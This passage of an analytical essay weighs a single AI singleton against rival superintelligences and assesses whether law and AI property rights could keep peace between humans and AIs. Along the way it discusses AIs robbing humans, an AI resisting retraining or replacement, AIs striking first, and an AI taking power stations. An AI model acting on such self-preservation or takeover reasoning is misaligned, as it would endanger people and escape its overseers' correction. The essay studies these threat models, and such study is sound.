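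**The two disasters may not be equally bad.** Bostrom's main worry about a singleton is that everything depends on it. When a single state goes bad, people can leave it, neighbours can intervene, and better-run countries offer a model for reform. None of these remedies is available if one bad ruler governs the whole world. If a war would destroy only half of what the groups value, its cumulative probability has to reach 10 per cent before its expected loss equals that of a bad singleton, which takes about 105 years.

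Rivals that stay separate lose resources even in peacetime. Yudkowsky argued that if many agents can attack each other, they will spend huge amounts on defence and deterrence and race to use up resources that nobody owns. If defence takes 2 per cent of everything for as long as the rivals stay separate, the 51 years shrink to 31. If it takes 5 per cent, the successor is the better choice from the start.

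A reader of Yudkowsky's post thought neighbours could keep order without a singleton. If someone filled a solar system with torture victims, a hundred neighbours could point enormous lasers at the culprit and demand that it stop. Another reader doubted that agents shaped by fierce competition would spend resources to protect strangers. The first replied that they could divide the culprit's property among themselves. The neighbours would also have to find out about the torture, which may not be visible from outside, so they would need some way to inspect each other.

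Waiting can be better than either choice if the peace is fairly stable. Suppose another 20 years of research would cut the chance of a badly built successor from 5 per cent to 2 per cent. At a war risk of 0.1 per cent a year, waiting and then building carries a total risk of 3.9 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for building now. At a war risk of 1 per cent a year, the total is about 20 per cent, so the rivals should build at once. One of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that a singleton can dissolve itself, but nobody can recall a wave of competing colonists once it has left. Waiting is therefore safest if the rivals also agree not to expand in the meantime.

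### Could ordinary law do the work?

Robin Hanson would rely on law rather than on a specially built successor or the right values. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he described asking economics students what robots they would want in the future. Most wanted weak, short-lived robots without values of their own. Hanson preferred robots as capable as possible, provided they obeyed the law, because they would make better trading partners. If robots get what they want mainly by trading, what they want matters much less. A commenter asked what would happen if the robots wanted to turn everything into paperclips.

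Hanson's answer depends on the law holding even though the robots could easily rob humans. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* suggests that it might hold, because law works when the members of a large group commit to defending whoever is attacked. Someone who wants to rob a minority must secretly recruit a majority, and anyone approached may report the plot. The plotters also have to worry that they could be robbed next.

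Suppose ten equally strong agents own 10 units each, and every round of robbery destroys 30 per cent of all property. If six rob the other four and then stop, each of the six ends up with 70/6, or about 11.7 units. But if four of the six then rob the other two, only 49 units are left, an average of about 8.2 across the six. An agent that doesn't know which side of the second robbery it would be on does better by obeying the law and keeping its 10 units if it thinks the chance of a second round is above about 48 per cent.

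Hanson's *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* makes the same argument about slippery slopes, and adds that groups with many ties to the rest of society are hard to attack because they hear of the plan early and can suggest other victims. For the same reason, *Chalmers Reply #2* recommends making the line between humans and robots less prominent and using the same institutions to keep the peace on both sides of it. If the line is sharp, robots might rob humans once without fearing that robots will be next.

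The ten-agent example also shows why Dai's reply to Hanson, that AIs able to merge would have no use for law, deserves to be taken seriously. If the six robbers merge first, no second round can follow. Their 11.7 units are then safe, and fear of a second round no longer protects the other four. Even without a merger, a few very powerful agents could plot more easily than millions could, and with only two blocs, there is no neutral majority to defend the victim. Hanson's law therefore seems most reliable in a world with many AIs of similar strength that can't easily merge, which is nearly the opposite of the world in which a joint successor is likely.

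*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives law the more limited task of keeping the peace between humans and AIs that are dangerous but could not easily defeat humanity. Under current law, a company owns its AI and will want to retrain or replace it if its goals are wrong. The AI has reason to resist, and each side has reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein would let such AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages.

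These rights would not make a peace treaty enforceable, because if one side destroyed the other, no victim would be left to sue. But courts can enforce ordinary deals, such as computing time in exchange for a cure for a cancer, and a long series of such deals could be worth more than victory.

In the earlier example of a surprise attack, A and B preferred a 60–40 split to open war, but A could get 65 by striking first, and B could get 45 the same way. If peace also brings each side 1 unit of gains from trade every year, then with a discount factor of 0.9, peace is worth 10 more to each side.

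| | B keeps the peace | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the peace** | 70, 50 | 35, 45 |
| **A attacks** | 65, 15 | 50, 30 |

With trade, each side prefers peace as long as it expects peace from the other, whereas without trade each did better to attack no matter what the other did. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack does better to attack as well. Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt. Salib and Goldstein think that granting rights early would help both sides expect cooperation, because it would show that humans intend to trade.

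The argument fails once the AI has little to lose from war and little to gain from trade. Salib and Goldstein think only an extremely powerful AI would be in that position. Even an AI better than humans at everything might hire them to maintain its computers, if that freed scarce chips for more valuable work. But if its scarcest resource were energy, which humans also need to live, it would do better to take the power stations. AIs that can easily coordinate with many copies of themselves might also stop needing human partners. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the AIs' rights, such as a ban on buying weapons or self-improving without human oversight.

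Courts and police would still enforce these contracts and duties, so the proposal keeps a guardian for small matters and relies on self-interest to prevent war. Two superintelligent rivals would have no court above them, though they might manage small trades without one. In the interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Filan asked whether reputation could replace contract law. Salib replied that reputation works best in small communities where the same parties deal repeatedly, and that large economies of strangers need courts. Trade would give the two rivals more to lose from war, but neither a court nor concern for its reputation would stop a side that could win quickly and then produce everything its victim used to sell.
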